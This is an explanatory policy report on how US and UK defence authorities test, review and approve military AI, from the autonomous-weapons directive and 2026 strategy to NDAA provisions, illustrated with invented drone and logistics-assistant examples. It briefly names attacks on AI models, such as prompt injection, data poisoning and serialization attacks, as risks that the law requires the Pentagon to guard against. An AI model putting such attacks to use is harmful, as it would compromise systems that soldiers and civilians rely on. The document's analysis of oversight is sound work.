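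The official also needs to know how well the alternative works. In the invented trial, crews reported 88 of 100 columns with the model's boxes and 80 with plain video. Most of the drone's value therefore comes from its camera, and the army could field it at once with the boxes off, then add them once the model passes its tests. Many systems, such as missiles that steer themselves, offer no such choice because they are useless without their software.

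### The extra review for autonomous weapons

An armed version of the drone might need a further review. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous one engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Under these definitions, the same airframe with the same model could fall into any of three categories:

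| Use of the drone | Category | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| It carries only a camera | Outside the directive | No |
| An operator selects one tank, and the drone steers itself into it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator selects a particular column, and the drone picks a tank in it | Semi-autonomous | No |
| An operator sends the drone to attack any tank of a certain model in a valley | Autonomous | Yes |

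The last two rows differ because a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, while a model of tank does not.

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development: the under secretaries for policy and for research and engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, in which the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the one for research and engineering.

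At the second approval, the officials verify that testers assessed the weapon in realistic conditions, including possible enemy action. They check that trained operators can understand the controls and switch functions off, that lawyers have completed a review, and that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings, data and use. Tests must also have shown that developers can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

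Reprogramming a weapon can trigger another review. The weapon needs one if its algorithms, missions, operating environment, targets or expected countermeasures differ "substantially" from those the officials approved, so that it falls outside the approved scope. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so a programme that retrains its model every month could reasonably call each change minor, even if the twelfth version behaves very differently from the first.

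The directive has no pass mark either. It requires programmes to minimise failures, which it defines as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while meeting the mission's objectives. It also requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation, and that human judgment does not have to mean manual control. Some flexibility is unavoidable in a rule that covers both torpedoes and small drones, but two groups of officials could follow the directive and reach opposite decisions from the same test report.

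Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised systems that strike objects such as missiles to defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, supervised systems that defend deployed robotic vehicles, and some non-lethal weapons used against equipment. The exemption for defending bases makes sense when a missile is seconds away, but it might also apply to a system like Patriot, whose automatic classification of targets contributed to the deaths of three airmen in 2003. Ordinary testing and approval would then have to catch any danger to friendly aircraft.

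The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the review by three senior officials "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver clause does not mention the directive's testing rules, which apply to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons however the Pentagon buys them. On a plain reading, an urgently needed weapon can skip the review but not the tests. The law now requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees in Congress of a waiver within 30 days, giving the reasons, the weapon concerned and how long the waiver will last, according to a summary by AGORA, a catalogue of AI laws and policies.

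Outsiders cannot tell how demanding the review is in practice. According to Breaking Defense (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it. Either no proposed weapon had met the conditions, or any that did had received a waiver. The statement predates the current directive and most of the recent growth in military AI, so it is weak evidence of current practice. The Congressional Research Service says senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States is developing lethal autonomous weapons.

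### AI systems outside the directive

The directive excludes unarmed platforms, mines, cyber capabilities and anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the scout drone or the logistics assistant. Michael Horowitz, then the official responsible for the policy, said other policies already governed cyber systems and the department saw no need to add them to the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023).

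Targeting software is the hardest case. Suppose a program combines video from 50 scout drones, ranks the vehicles it finds and sends the list to an artillery headquarters, where an officer approves each strike. The program doesn't fire anything itself, but if the officer has eight seconds for each target, its ranking may largely determine what the guns hit.

*Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the directive should cover any software agent that can select and engage targets once activated, whether it sits inside a munition or commands one. The paper argues that the definition already depends on what a system does, but officials still tend to apply it to the munition itself.

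The existing text defines semi-autonomous weapons to include weapon systems that use autonomy to cue targets to operators or to prioritise selected ones, so a ranking program that belongs to a weapon system already has to meet the testing rules. It is unclear whether those rules also apply to a program that an army buys separately as an information tool and later connects to the guns. The wider definition would settle this for software that can act without an operator, but it would still not require a senior review of the program in the artillery example, because an officer approves each strike. A trial with deliberately wrong targets could test whether eight seconds is enough for a real decision.

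### The update ordered in June 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. Public sources do not show whether the Pentagon met the deadline, so the 2023 rules described here may already have changed. By law the Secretary must tell the defence committees about any change within 30 days, but that does not guarantee prompt publication.

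The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also to test AI systems and ensure that they are reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It requires agencies to prevent vendors from making material changes to a system that troops depend on unless the government knows and approves. This would rule out the unannounced model update that spoiled the drone's test results in the earlier example.

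War on the Rocks criticised the memorandum for naming no office responsible for assurance and directing no money to it. The criticism is partly fair. The memorandum does give the Director of National Intelligence and the Secretary of War, acting through the Director of the National Security Agency, 120 days to submit standard test methods. It also asks for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money. But it does not identify who can stop a system that fails. The commentary also says the memorandum requires agencies to deploy new models within a month. That deadline is not in the public text and appears to come from the Pentagon's January strategy.

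### British rules and the legal review of weapons

The British Ministry of Defence's main rules on AI are in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They apply to AI across defence, so they would cover a British version of the scout drone, armed or unarmed, and the logistics assistant. Defence organisations must appoint Responsible AI Senior Officers, and programmes must address ethical, safety and security risks throughout a system's life.

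This breadth spares British officials from having to decide, as the Americans must, when an information tool becomes part of a weapon. It also gives them far more systems to examine, from missile guidance to software that sorts invoices, so they have to match the scrutiny to the risk. Like the American directive, JSP 936 leaves performance thresholds to individual programmes. It is internal policy, which the ministry can change without a vote in Parliament.

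British weapons must also undergo a legal review. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Britain is a party to the treaty and the United States is not, but Pentagon policy requires its own legal reviews. For an autonomous weapon, American lawyers complete a preliminary review before formal development and a full one before fielding.

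Lawyers depend on test results to decide, among other things, whether soldiers can direct the weapon at military targets and keep it away from civilians. In the earlier desert example, only about a third of the model's boxes contained a vehicle, so an armed drone that attacked every box would usually hit something else. That might be tolerable if it always hit rocks instead, and unlawful if it often hit farmhouses. A lawyer who sees only the 95% detection rate could not tell which case applies.

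Like a test result, a legal review can go out of date. If a weapon's approval depends on its error rate over empty desert, moving it to a farming district raises the legal question again. The treaty does not specify how states must conduct these reviews or require them to publish the results, so it is difficult to compare how strict the reviews are.

China is a party to the protocol too, so Article 36 binds it. It has published little about how its armed forces test or approve AI systems. In a 2022 working paper for UN talks, China listed five features of the autonomous weapons it considered unacceptable, including that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. If a weapon must have all five to be unacceptable, one with a working off switch would not qualify. The paper is good evidence of China's negotiating position, but it does not show what a Chinese programme must prove before fielding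 a drone.

### The operational test office after the cuts

All these decisions depend on someone outside the programme having the time and knowledge to question its evidence. In the United States, much of that work falls to the Pentagon's operational test office. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the office to eliminate "non-statutory or redundant functions" and cut its civilian workforce. GAO counted the authorised civilian posts:

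| Part of the office | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026, the office had regained 15 of the 59 posts it had lost. The cyber programme was almost back to its old size, which should help with attacks on networks and data. The land warfare group, which would naturally oversee an army drone, had only five of its 19 posts left.

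The number of programmes under the office's oversight also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. GAO says several factors contributed, so not all 92 removals can be attributed to the staff cuts. Even with fewer programmes, the number per post rose from about three before the cuts to nearly four in January 2026. These ratios are rough because the staff totals include administrative posts and leave out military staff and contractors.

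The Pentagon's case for the cuts is sound where two offices did the same work, and GAO found that the changes streamlined some processes. The case is weaker for work cut because it was "non-statutory". The law requires the office to approve operational test plans for major programmes, the most expensive ones. A cheap drone might never qualify, even if the army buys thousands.

Some of the office's action officers, who assess individual programmes, told GAO that the loss of expertise raised the risk that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. These are the views of people whose colleagues had just lost their jobs, and GAO did not count any such weapons. It was easier to verify that work on a support contract stopped, which disrupted access to test data for about two months, and that the office lost secure rooms its staff needed for classified work.

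The action officers also feared that the armed services could use middle-tier acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons, to avoid some operational and live-fire tests. GAO has asked whether the office needs an explicit duty to oversee such programmes. An army that wanted the drone quickly might well choose this route, so a gap in oversight here would affect many AI systems. The office was still analysing its workload and staffing in June 2026, after questions from Congress.

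The cuts also showed that the office's independence is limited, since the Secretary can reduce its size even though programme managers cannot change its findings. Other plans could bring testers closer to users. The Senate's defence bill for fiscal 2027 would give a proposed command for autonomous systems its own operational test authority, according to the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. Testers inside such a command would know the soldiers' needs well, but they might find it awkward to fail a weapon that their commander had promised to deliver.

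### Why testing gets blamed for delay

The Pentagon wants weapons sooner, and programmes that run late often cite problems found in testing. GAO examined the department's test policies in a December 2025 report. Major programmes expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver a first usable capability, up from about 10 years for the programmes GAO reviewed in 2019.

GAO called testing the "canary in the coal mine". In its view, programmes regularly start with unrealistic plans, including optimistic guesses about how well the weapon will do in tests. When the tests reveal faults, costs rise and schedules slip. If GAO is right, cutting the tests would bring the delivery date forward, but the weapon would still have its faults and soldiers would be the ones to discover them.

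GAO compared the Pentagon's policies with practices that leading companies use to develop products quickly. They involve testers early, test in repeated rounds, collect users' opinions throughout and use digital twins, which are detailed computer models of the product. The Pentagon's rules for major and middle-tier programmes, which account for most spending on new weapons, left out most of these practices. Its rules for software and urgent purchases included somewhat more of them.

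For the drone, early involvement could mean that a tester reads the contract before anyone signs it and asks why the training pictures include none from dawn flights. Fixing the gap then would take a few extra flights, while finding it in the final exercise would require another round of retraining and retesting. The comparison has limits, because a company that sells a faulty product can usually recall it, and its customers are not trying to make the product fail. Digital twins may also help less with trained models than with engines, since a simulated desert can leave out the detail that causes the model to make mistakes.

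GAO made 13 recommendations. The Pentagon and the armed services agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one, a Navy requirement to plan for continuing feedback from users. All 13 were still open in March 2026, according to GAO. The Pentagon planned to revise its main test policies by the end of 2026 and to finish the related acquisition policies in January 2028.

A November 2025 memo directed the department to reduce test oversight, streamline test requirements and modernise its test infrastructure. GAO had already sent its draft to the Pentagon and did not assess the memo. Better infrastructure and simpler paperwork would fit GAO's advice, but less oversight doesn't follow from it, because GAO recommended giving testers more influence at the start.

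### The January 2026 strategy in its own words

The AI strategy that Hegseth signed on 9 January 2026 is the clearest statement of the case for speed. In it, the Department of War describes military AI as a race and says "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", but does not estimate either risk.

The strategy orders the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to arrange deliveries with vendors in a way that "enables the latest models to be deployed within 30 days of public release", and it makes vendors' ability to meet this schedule a main criterion for choosing future models. The passage requires the department to be able to deploy a model in 30 days. It doesn't require every office to use every new model or specify which tests must come first. An official could therefore have the new model ready on day 30 and still refuse to switch it on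 for a dangerous task. But the strategy discourages such refusals, because it ranks projects by speed and impact and bases future funding mainly on usage and effect on the mission.

The strategy lists testing among the "blockers" to be removed, and gives the monthly Barrier Removal Board authority to "waive non-statutory requirements". The text does not require the board to record its reasons, set an expiry date for each waiver or inform the testers. The board comes under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose organisation also oversees developmental testing and issues the Pentagon's guidance on testing AI. The same organisation can therefore set a test requirement and waive it. Its waivers might be well informed, since its staff understand the tests, but the managers of a rushed programme would not have to persuade anyone independent.

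It is unclear whether the board could waive the testing rules in Directive 3000.09. The strategy's wording seems broad enough to cover them because, like the rules on test datasets, they are department policy. But the only waiver the directive itself provides for is the Deputy Secretary's waiver of the senior review. If the board waived the testing rules under its own authority, the Pentagon might argue that the waiver was not issued "under" the directive and that it therefore had no duty to notify Congress. No public case has tested this reading.

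The January strategy can also change the senior review without changing the directive. Officials reviewing a weapon with AI must check it against the department's ethical principles for AI and its plan for responsible AI. The strategy requires all existing AI guidance to be brought into line with its aims, so what this check requires could change.

The projects chosen to show this faster approach had six months to give their first demonstrations. The department missed that deadline and said nothing publicly about the projects' status, according to War on the Rocks. The missed deadline suggests that testing rules were not the only cause of delay, though it doesn't discredit the strategy.

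### How much is speed worth?

Hegseth reasons that an unarmed or badly equipped soldier is also in danger. In a speech reported in Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*, he said the department now treats barriers, including testing, as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences". This is a reasonable way to think about delay, because if a patrol drives into an ambush that the scout drone would have spotted, the months the drone spent on a test range are part of the cause.

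The best evidence for this argument comes from the war in Ukraine. Drones carry out about 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. Delta, the software Ukraine uses to coordinate its forces, began in 2016 as a digital map made by volunteers and grew one application at a time as units asked for more. Its makers could not have learned on a test range which features soldiers would want three years later. Use in the field also exposes equipment to real jamming, dirt and bored operators.

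CSIS is less convincing about Russia's progress on autonomy. It says in one passage that nobody has fielded complete autonomy on board a drone, and in another that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems. It also doesn't estimate how many people die because of a delay. It recommends that the US begin experimenting with autonomy in training and exercises, and carefully evaluate where systems fail. This recommendation supports earlier testing under realistic conditions, but gives little support to sending untested models to war.

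The evidence on the other side includes the Air Force's overconfident target-recognition program, the Navy's drone-boat collision and the Army's insecure command prototype. In each case, a test or review found the fault before the system was used in combat. Project Maven also kept a worse model out of service by holding back an urgent update.

Operators can also stop using an untested system. War on the Rocks argues that they learn to distrust a model whose failures nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The commentary gives no field measurements, but the mechanism is plausible. A crew that has switched the boxes off because of false alarms may leave them off after an update has fixed the problem, in which case the army would gain nothing from having fielded the model early.

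A simple calculation shows what the two sides need to settle. Suppose a sound drone prevents two ambushes a month, while one with a hidden flaw causes three extra ones because convoys trust an empty screen. A two-month test would find the flaw. Let p be the chance that the drone has it, and m the number of months in use before the unit notices and withdraws the drone. Over a year, fielding at once prevents

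24(1 − p) − 3mp

ambushes, and testing first prevents 20(1 − p). Fielding at once is better if p is less than 4/(4 + 3m).

If crews notice the flaw within two months, the army should field the drone immediately unless the chance of a flaw is above 40%. If nobody notices it for the whole year, the limit drops to 10%. A less reliable test makes waiting less attractive, so the 10% limit rises to 16% if the test finds the flaw only half the time.

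The figures are invented, but they suggest that fielding quickly is safest when the remaining faults are easy to notice. Crews will notice an overheating chip or a dead radio link on the first day, so an army can learn about these in use with little harm. They may never notice a column that the model missed, and an enemy may save its best disguise for an important attack, so the army should test for those faults before fielding, even when the unit is impatient. The calculation leaves out the option of fielding the camera without the boxes, which would prevent many of the ambushes while the model is still being tested.

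Field results can mislead in another way if officials use them to choose between systems. Project Agincourt, which Hegseth set up in September 2026, is preparing a new command for autonomous warfare that is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its leaders wrote in October that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would decide which systems to expand and which to cut (MeriTalk, *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*). These are better evidence than a vendor's claims, but if ten similar drones fly 20 missions each, the one with the best record may simply have met the easiest enemies. A fair comparison would assign missions at random, which few commanders will do in a battle.

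Some critics of rushed fielding want narrower approvals instead of slower ones. A former chief AI officer of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency argues in The Cipher Brief's *Breaking Down our "Red October" Moment for AI* that officials should approve a model for particular uses, after scoring it statistically in conditions like those of the mission, rather than rely on a general approval for government use. Within a week of a model's release, officials might then let the logistics assistant use it to find stock figures, but they would run longer tests before letting the assistant draft fuel plans. The article goes too far in claiming that high-performing AI is the safest AI. With an accurate model, the drone's crews reported more columns but became worse at finding the ones the model missed.

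Hegseth's September 2026 memo on weapons against enemy drones contains a version of this compromise. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes rules under which commanders weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon. If testing suggests the risk is low or manageable, officials issue an interim, conditional or time-limited approval while the remaining paperwork continues. Lawyers should finish weapon reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon issued a corrected copy in November.

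Interim approval suits AI well because test results go out of date anyway. The memo's rule on sharing results is riskier. When one service has cleared a component, a use or a test result, others must use that evidence to speed up their own approvals. A service also may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. For a radio or a gun mount, this saves months. But a model that recognises small drones over a desert may do badly over a harbour full of gulls, so an official who relies on another unit's results should first check where that unit tested the model. If officials don't count a new location as a material change, the rule could prevent a repeat test that is needed.

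## Requiring vulnerability studies by law

The Pentagon wrote most of the test rules described so far and can waive them, but it can waive an act of Congress only if the act allows it. Since 2023 Congress has ordered studies, policies and committees on military AI, though it has rarely made the fielding of a system depend on the results.

Most of these orders are in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the yearly act that sets defence policy. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, an analysis from the Institute for Law & AI, call it one of the few bills that Congress has to pass every year, which makes it a good vehicle for AI proposals. Section numbers restart with each act, which can mislead anyone looking for the vulnerability study. The study is in Section 1545 of the fiscal 2024 act, but Section 1545 of the fiscal 2026 act orders a yearly report on the work of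 the Pentagon's Mission Assurance Coordination Board, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

### From a Senate amendment to Section 1545

In July 2023 the Senate added four AI proposals to its version of the fiscal 2024 National Defense Authorization Act. Democrats Chuck Schumer and Martin Heinrich and Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young sponsored them, as reported in DefenseScoop's *Lawmakers pass AI ‘Group of Four’ amendments package in Senate NDAA*. One proposal required the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer to study the vulnerabilities of AI-enabled military applications. The others dealt with a bug bounty, data sharing and the regulation of AI in finance.

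*FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) lists the study as Section 6098 of the Senate's version and shows no equivalent in the House committee's version. The study therefore had to get through negotiations with a chamber that had not proposed it. On 17 October the same four senators reintroduced the package as a separate bill, S. 3050, the *Artificial Intelligence Advancement Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023). They may have wanted a fallback in case the negotiators dropped it.

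The negotiators kept the study in a revised form, and it became law on 22 December 2023. Its text is in the U.S. Congress' *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023). The study had to cover:

- the research needed to make military AI easier to explain and interpret, and how the results would move from the laboratory into use
- risks to the privacy, security and accuracy of "foundational" models, including whether existing testing and auditing can keep track of them over time
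- the ways in which several AI applications affect one another, and whether this makes new behaviour harder to detect
- the effect of "increased agency", meaning applications that do more on their own
- whether decision-support tools linked to AI would survive in a contested environment, and whether anyone could trace how they reached a result
- the metrics, staff and test facilities the Pentagon has for continuing this work, and the research gaps it is not funding

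The act defines a foundational model as a generative model that developers train on broad unlabelled data and can adapt to different tasks with little extra training. The invented logistics assistant's model would qualify, but the scout drone's detector would not. The rest of the study covers both, because the act doesn't limit "AI-enabled military applications" to any type of model.

The items on interaction and agency were well chosen. Richard and colleagues' 2026 review of agents, described earlier, found that existing test methods work less well in similar situations, when agents exchange messages and when an agent chooses its own next step.

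The section does not require anyone to test a system, though. The Pentagon could have completed every item from documents and interviews. Although the heading includes the phrase "study to analyze vulnerability," the text mostly calls for an assessment of the Pentagon's ability to find weaknesses, rather than a list of weaknesses in particular weapons.

### How the law differs from the bill

| | S. 3050, October 2023 | Section 1545, December 2023 |
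|---|---|---|
| Who completes the study | Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer | Secretary of Defense |
| Who gives the interim briefing | The same officer | The same officer |
| Offices to consult | DARPA, the operational test office and the under secretaries for research and for policy, with others as appropriate | None named |
| Deterrence | Implications for "deterrence systems based on systems warfare" | Dropped |
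| Attacks on systems of systems | Vulnerability to "systems confrontation" | Dropped |
| Ethical principles | Obstacles to following them in decision-support tools | Dropped |
| Deadlines | Briefing in 180 days, report in a year | The same |

Giving the duty to the Secretary helps because the Secretary can order the Army to hand over test results, while the AI officer can only request them from services that may not want to share them. But the Secretary has hundreds of duties to Congress and delegates nearly all of them. Because the AI officer still had to brief Congress at the halfway point, that office probably remained responsible for the work.

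The final law's omission of the list of offices may matter more. The Senate bill would have required the study's author to coordinate with the operational test office, whose staff regularly see weapons fail and do not work for the people promoting AI. The office could not have vetoed the study, and a determined author could have ignored its comments, but the draft would have reached someone likely to object. The final law allowed the Secretary to consult the same offices but did not require it.

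"Systems confrontation", a term associated with Chinese military writing, means attacking the connections between an opponent's sensors, headquarters and weapons instead of destroying the weapons one by one. For example, an enemy might feed false reports to the logistics assistant so that fuel goes to the wrong battalion and the scout drones that need it stay on the ground. The drones and the assistant could each still pass their own tests. The final law covers interactions between AI applications, but mainly as a source of unexpected behaviour. A study could cover that fully without considering an enemy who causes the interaction on purpose.

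### What became of the study

The interim briefing was due by 19 June 2024 and the final report by 22 December 2024. Congress required an unclassified report, with a classified annex if needed, and told the Pentagon to send it to the defence committees, but didn't require anyone to publish it. The Pentagon could therefore have met or missed both deadlines without the public knowing, and the statute alone is not evidence of whether it delivered the study.

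A May 2026 draft bill in the House lists earlier laws that a new scheme for deploying AI must fit in with. The list includes Section 1544 of the fiscal 2024 act and two sections of the fiscal 2026 act, but not Section 1545. This is weak evidence that the study required by Section 1545 had little influence. The section may have been left out only because a study ends once it is delivered, while a policy stays in force and can conflict with a new one. Either way, the study placed no binding requirements on later officials.

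One of Congress's questions was whether testing of foundational models was adequate. Thirteen days before the report was due, the Pentagon published a manual on operational testing of AI that excludes generative AI. The exclusion is close to a public admission that operational testing of foundational models was not adequate.

### A bug bounty that nobody has to run

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws. Section 1542 of the fiscal 2024 act required the AI officer to develop one within 180 days for foundational models that the Pentagon was bringing into use, if Congress funded it. The act says only that the officer "may carry out" the programme, and the Pentagon does not have to run it in order to adopt a model.

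Section 1542 requires the office to design a bounty, so a written plan would satisfy it. Congress also required a briefing within a year and contracts that allow participation in the bounty "as may be appropriate". The contract requirement is more useful, because outsiders who probe a vendor's model without permission may break the vendor's terms of service. In January 2025, the Pentagon reported a crowdsourced test of medical chatbots that used a similar approach, but the test doesn't show that the office produced the programme described in Section 1542.

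One argument for leaving the choice open is that a bounty works badly for a model on a classified network, where few outsiders could take part, though it works well for a chatbot that thousands of people can try from home. Congress could have addressed this by requiring the bounty for unclassified systems and making it optional for the rest.

### A process that can stop a system

Section 1544 goes further than either the study or the bounty. It orders a process in which the Pentagon assesses whether an AI technology complies with a framework for testing and evaluation, reports and repairs any technology that does not, and, if the repairs fail, stops using it until an effective repair is possible. Kaushik and colleagues' tracker shows a similar proposal in Section 220 of the House version, so the idea seems to have come from the House.

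For the logistics assistant, the framework might require that summaries omit no more than one important fact in 50. If the assistant omits one in 10 and the vendor cannot improve it, the brigade has to switch it off. No other provision in the fiscal 2024 AI subtitle requires a unit to stop using a system that falls short.

The process depends on which framework the AI officer chooses. The officer could select one with strict limits on errors, or one that mostly checks whether a programme has filled in the right documents. The section does require clear criteria, which must account for weaknesses that Chinese, Russian or other foreign AI could exploit. It sets no deadline for the Pentagon to assess any particular system, and it doesn't require assessment before first use. An unassessed system can stay in service because it has not been "determined not to be in compliance".

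Congress gave the Pentagon 120 days, until 20 April 2024, to complete this process and 14 other tasks, including creating a common vocabulary for AI and a plan for defending its staff against hostile AI. Such a short deadline makes officials more likely to relabel an existing framework than to write a demanding one. The section requires only one report, a briefing at 150 days, so Congress would not routinely learn how many systems the Pentagon had assessed or whether it had ever stopped using one.

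### The fiscal 2026 act

Basumallik and colleagues count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act that became law on 18 December 2025. Four of them relate to finding weaknesses before a system is deployed.

| Section | Duty | First date | Later dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | A Pentagon-wide policy on the cybersecurity of AI, and a review of current practice | Policy by 16 June 2026 | Report on the review by 31 August 2026 |
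| 1513 | A framework of security requirements for companies that supply AI | Status update by 16 June 2026 | Changes to contract rules follow |
| 1533 | A team to write a standard assessment for AI models | Team in place by 1 June 2026 | Assessment framework by 1 June 2027, major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 |
| 1535 | A committee of senior officials on advanced AI | Committee in place by 1 April 2026 | Report by 31 January 2027, committee ends on 31 December 2027 |

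The U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) requires the policy to address threats including prompt injection, model extraction, tampering, supply-chain attacks and "serialization" attacks, which hide harmful code in the file that stores a model. The policy must also set standards for testing, auditing and monitoring. The Congressional Research Service includes data poisoning among the risks that Section 1512 covers, but it is not on the enacted list. Basumallik and colleagues find data poisoning in Section 1513.

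Section 1512 is about cybersecurity, so the Pentagon could carry it out in full without testing a drone against physical countermeasures such as nets or paint. The review it requires might reveal more than the policy, because it must assess the risks from both authorised and unauthorised AI software and identify gaps in current protection and what further powers or money the Pentagon needs.

Section 1513 covers insider threats, data poisoning and tampering by an adversary, and it applies to the contractors who build, store or host the models. It is therefore the provision most relevant to the hypothetical spy at the labelling firm. The Pentagon must weigh the drawbacks of "slowing down" AI development against the security benefits. Basumallik and colleagues contrast this with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which favours speed, and they suspect that the same preference will shape how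 it weighs the two. If it does, the required comparison will have little effect.

Section 1533 comes closest to requiring recurring tests. A team under the AI officer must write a standard assessment that includes performance standards, test procedures and security requirements, with levels of scrutiny that depend on how the Pentagon will use the model. Congress sensibly set no performance thresholds, because a threshold written into law in 2025 could be useless by 2027. But this leaves the team free to set thresholds that are easy to meet.

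The section's definition of a "major" system is harder to defend. It covers systems with at least 500 users a year and excludes those still in research or testing. If an army gave the scout drone to 200 crews of two, the drone would have only 400 users and would be exempt from the compulsory assessment, but a tool that helps 600 clerks book travel would require one. Basumallik and colleagues point out that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users. The drafters presumably chose the number of users because it is easy to count, but it is a poor measure of how serious the consequences of a model's errors would be.

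The act allows more than two years to complete the assessments, which is slow for a field in which vendors release new models several times a year.

The committee under Section 1535 must instead prepare policy for advanced AI, including artificial general intelligence, which could match people across most kinds of mental work. The Deputy Secretary and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff chair the committee, which must meet at least once every three months. Basumallik and colleagues calculate that it may meet only three or four times before its report is due, and they note that Congress gave it no staff or budget of its own. They worry that busy principals will send subordinates, who will write a report that satisfies the law but avoids the difficult disagreements. The committee could help plan future testing, but it is unlikely to find faults in individual systems such as drones.

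There is little public evidence of compliance. Basumallik and colleagues found no public sign that the committee existed as of 30 June 2026, three months after its deadline, though they add that the law doesn't require the Pentagon to announce it. Senator Jim Banks had written in March to request a staff briefing within 60 days. On Section 1513, *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, notes that the mid-June deadline for the status update has passed and argues that the framework's content now matters more than its punctuality. The passing of the deadline doesn't show whether the Pentagon delivered the update. The same is true of the deadlines for the June policy and August report under Section 1512, which the Pentagon could also deliver without publishing.

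Section 1533 allows better oversight because the team must brief the defence committees within 30 days of each main milestone. Members who have heard nothing by early July 2026 can ask why.

### The bills for fiscal 2027

The House's bill for fiscal 2027 would bring Congress closer to addressing faults that appear in use. The details below come from a subcommittee's May 2026 draft, published in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*. The wording changed later, since Basumallik and colleagues quote a requirement about the responsibility of human commanders that is not in the May draft.

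Its Section 1501 would create a central programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could report in good faith without punishment. The definition of a vulnerability includes any exploitable weakness or "systemic issue" that could materially affect the mission, so both the enemy's paint and the move to the forest would count. Near misses would count too. An official would decide whether each report needs a response locally, from the programme or across the whole department. For department-wide problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any planned fix was in place before units continued to use the system.

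This would be a large improvement on a single study, because crews in one desert could learn from what a crew in another discovered. However, the duty to confirm a fix applies only if the official puts the problem in the top category. The scheme would also collect only the failures that people notice, so it would leave out any column that the drone and its operator both miss.

Section 1512 of the draft would turn the Pentagon's 30-day goal for deploying new models into law for shared platforms such as its generative AI portal. It would require adversarial testing, a register of model versions and compliance with existing test rules. But the measurements it orders are of the time taken to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update a system, and the yearly report to Congress would describe progress towards 30 days. Officials would probably improve their speed, because they would have to report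 it every year but would not have to report their error rate.

Section 1513 of the same draft would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons. It would extend the policy to AI that recommends targets or "materially influence[s]" decisions about force, which would settle the uncertainty over the artillery ranking program in the previous section. The committee's summary says the policy must provide for "rapid revalidation" of systems, but the bill text calls for procedures for "rapidly fielding capabilities following material changes" to software, models or data. Revalidation means checking a changed system again, while rapid fielding could mean checking it less. Drafters who want changed systems to be revalidated should write that requirement into the bill.

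The Senate's version "goes much further still" on autonomous weapons, according to Basumallik and colleagues. It sets out the policy in more detail and keeps the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", but does not specify what happens to the existing waiver.

The House Armed Services Committee approved the fiscal 2027 NDAA on 4 June, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). The full House passed the bill by 216 votes to 212, as Williams reported on 23 July in *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill* (2026). The Senate's bill is S. 4784, which the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* cites for its military pay rise. As of 17 November 2026, Congress still had to negotiate a common text and pass it, according to Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026).

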